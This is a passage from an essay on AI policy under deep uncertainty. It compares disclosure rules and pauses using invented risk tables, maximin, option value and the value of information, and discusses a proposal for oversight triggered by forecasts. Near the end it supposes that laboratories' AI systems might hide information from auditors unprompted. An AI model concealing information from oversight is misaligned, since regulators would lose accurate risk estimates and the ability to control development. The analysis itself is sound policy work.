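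Another reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% risk would justify economically large action. That answers people who dismiss the danger as remote, but 1% is the baseline risk, and a particular law might change it by one part in a billion or not at all.

Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works. This would filter out far-fetched scenarios on both sides, including those in which a rule backfires. Applied strictly, though, it would rule out every measure against an unprecedented event. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* takes a middle position. It reviews 19 studies and rates loss of control as "weakly plausible", largely because none of the experiments closely resembled real use. It argues that weak evidence of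 a catastrophic danger is a reason to look for better evidence rather than to dismiss the danger.

### Rules that need no single estimate

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, say that AI regulators face deep uncertainty, because neither they nor technologists can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm will follow. An analyst in that position may have several models of the future and no good way to assign probabilities to them. Here are three invented models, with the risk of catastrophe over a decade under each policy.

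| Model (invented risks) | No new rule | Disclosure rule | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time helps: researchers use a pause to make AI safer | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Rivals catch up: less careful developers take over | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Control is easy | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |

Analysts who use robust decision making look for a policy that performs acceptably in all the models, even if it is not the best in any. They may run a policy through thousands of models, find the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it. They don't need to assign probabilities to the models, but the result can depend on what they count as acceptable. If a policy must never raise the risk, the disclosure rule passes, but the pause fails because it raises the risk when rivals catch up. If a policy must keep the risk below 15% in every model, only the pause passes.

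Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Applied to outcomes, it can't rank these policies, because catastrophe remains possible under all of them. Applied to models, it compares the highest risk that any model gives for each policy, which is 20% with no rule, 18% with disclosure and 14% with a pause, so it favours the pause. If the analyst added a fourth model in which a pause leads to a war over enforcement and a 25% risk of catastrophe, maximin would favour disclosure, however unlikely that war was.

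The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends only a limited use of maximin. He thinks it can make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities, the worst case is far worse than the alternatives, and preventing it doesn't require giving up too much or create comparable dangers. Broughel cites him as a critic of the broader precautionary principle who argues that precautions carry risks too. The disclosure rule easily meets Sunstein's limits. The pause might not, because it would delay the benefits of AI and could raise the risk from 10% to 14%.

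A third approach is to choose policies that keep options open. With a disclosure rule, for example, legislators can still pause development later, when they know more. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of policy. They oppose a moratorium but would spend almost without limit on government expertise and information, since the cost is small compared with the stakes. Gibson and Tang also treat regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon, although they would err on the side of caution in the meantime. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses the same idea to argue against passing AI bills now, because a regulator that waits can still act when new information arrives.

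This reasoning assumes that a pause will still be an option later. Kolt and colleagues note that lockdowns and border closures work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the disease has spread. A pause on AI could likewise become useless once developers have released the weights of dangerous models. Pausing now also preserves an option, because developers can go ahead later, though they may not be able to regain a lead lost to rivals. Someone who wants to preserve options should therefore prefer disclosure if a pause will remain possible for years, and may prefer an immediate pause if the opportunity is about to disappear.

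### Finding out before choosing

The same invented table shows what better information could be worth. Suppose "time helps" and "rivals catch up" are equally likely, and leave out the third model. A legislator who has to choose now faces an average risk of 11% with the pause and 13.5% with disclosure, so she would choose the pause. If she could first learn which model was right, she would pause development in one case and require disclosure in the other, for an average risk of

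(8% + 9%) / 2 = 8.5%.

Perfect information is therefore worth 2.5 percentage points. Following a study that identified the right model 80% of the time would lower the risk to 10%, so the study would be worth 1 point. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, that point is worth $142 billion, far more than any study costs. But a study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because following it would give a risk of 11.5%, and she would do better to ignore it and choose the pause.

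She also has to count the risk added while she waits. If the 80% study takes a year, and a year without a rule adds more than 1 point of risk, she should decide now. She might instead pause development during the study, if the pause would be easy to end.

A pause can also cut off information about harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. That makes sense for common, reversible harms, such as bad financial advice. But if the first clear sign of a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, regulators have to learn about the worst dangers from confined tests, near misses and what happens inside laboratories instead.

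### Oversight triggered by forecasts

Abaluck proposes to collect that inside information continuously and to restrict development only when it looks bad enough. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems, built on models from different developers, with access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. To protect trade secrets, the systems would work in a sealed environment and release only probabilities, with explanations for regulators. Forecasts would trigger the restrictions because Abaluck worries that waiting until a model has shown a dangerous ability, as many existing proposals do, could be too late.

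Each forecast would have to define an event as precisely as a betting contract does, as in his example of a biological incident involving GPT-7. The forecasts would be for 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Those horizons suit a trigger, because regulators need to know about imminent danger, but they would miss harm from a system that behaved well for its first two years.

Abaluck does not specify the threshold. He says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action, and much lower risks might too. Regulators would also need a rule for combining several risks, and he suggests they might use the highest. That could understate the danger, since two independent risks of 4% each give a 7.8% chance of at least one disaster.

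Crossing the threshold would most naturally lead to a pause on developing more advanced models while people audit the laboratory. Work could resume once the forecast probability of disaster if work resumed had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. This gives the pause a definite condition for ending, which many proposals lack. The pause might still never end, because the forecast should fall only if somebody makes the planned work safer or learns that it was already safe.

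Laboratories could also try to lower the forecast by hiding information, and their AI systems might do so without being told to. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties, including criminal liability, but accepts that regulators probably couldn't prevent all concealment by the systems. The proposal also requires AI forecasters to be accurate about rare catastrophes, and nobody has shown that they are.

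He also concedes that these forecasts can show that some action is needed but not which one. They estimate the risk if the laboratory follows its plans, not how a rule would change that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast risk of catastrophe is 5% if a company releases its next model as planned. Identity checks on users would cut this to 1%, while a six-month pause would cut it only to 4%. The 5% forecast would trigger the pause, although the checks would reduce the risk four times as much. To choose between them, regulators need a separate forecast for each remedy.
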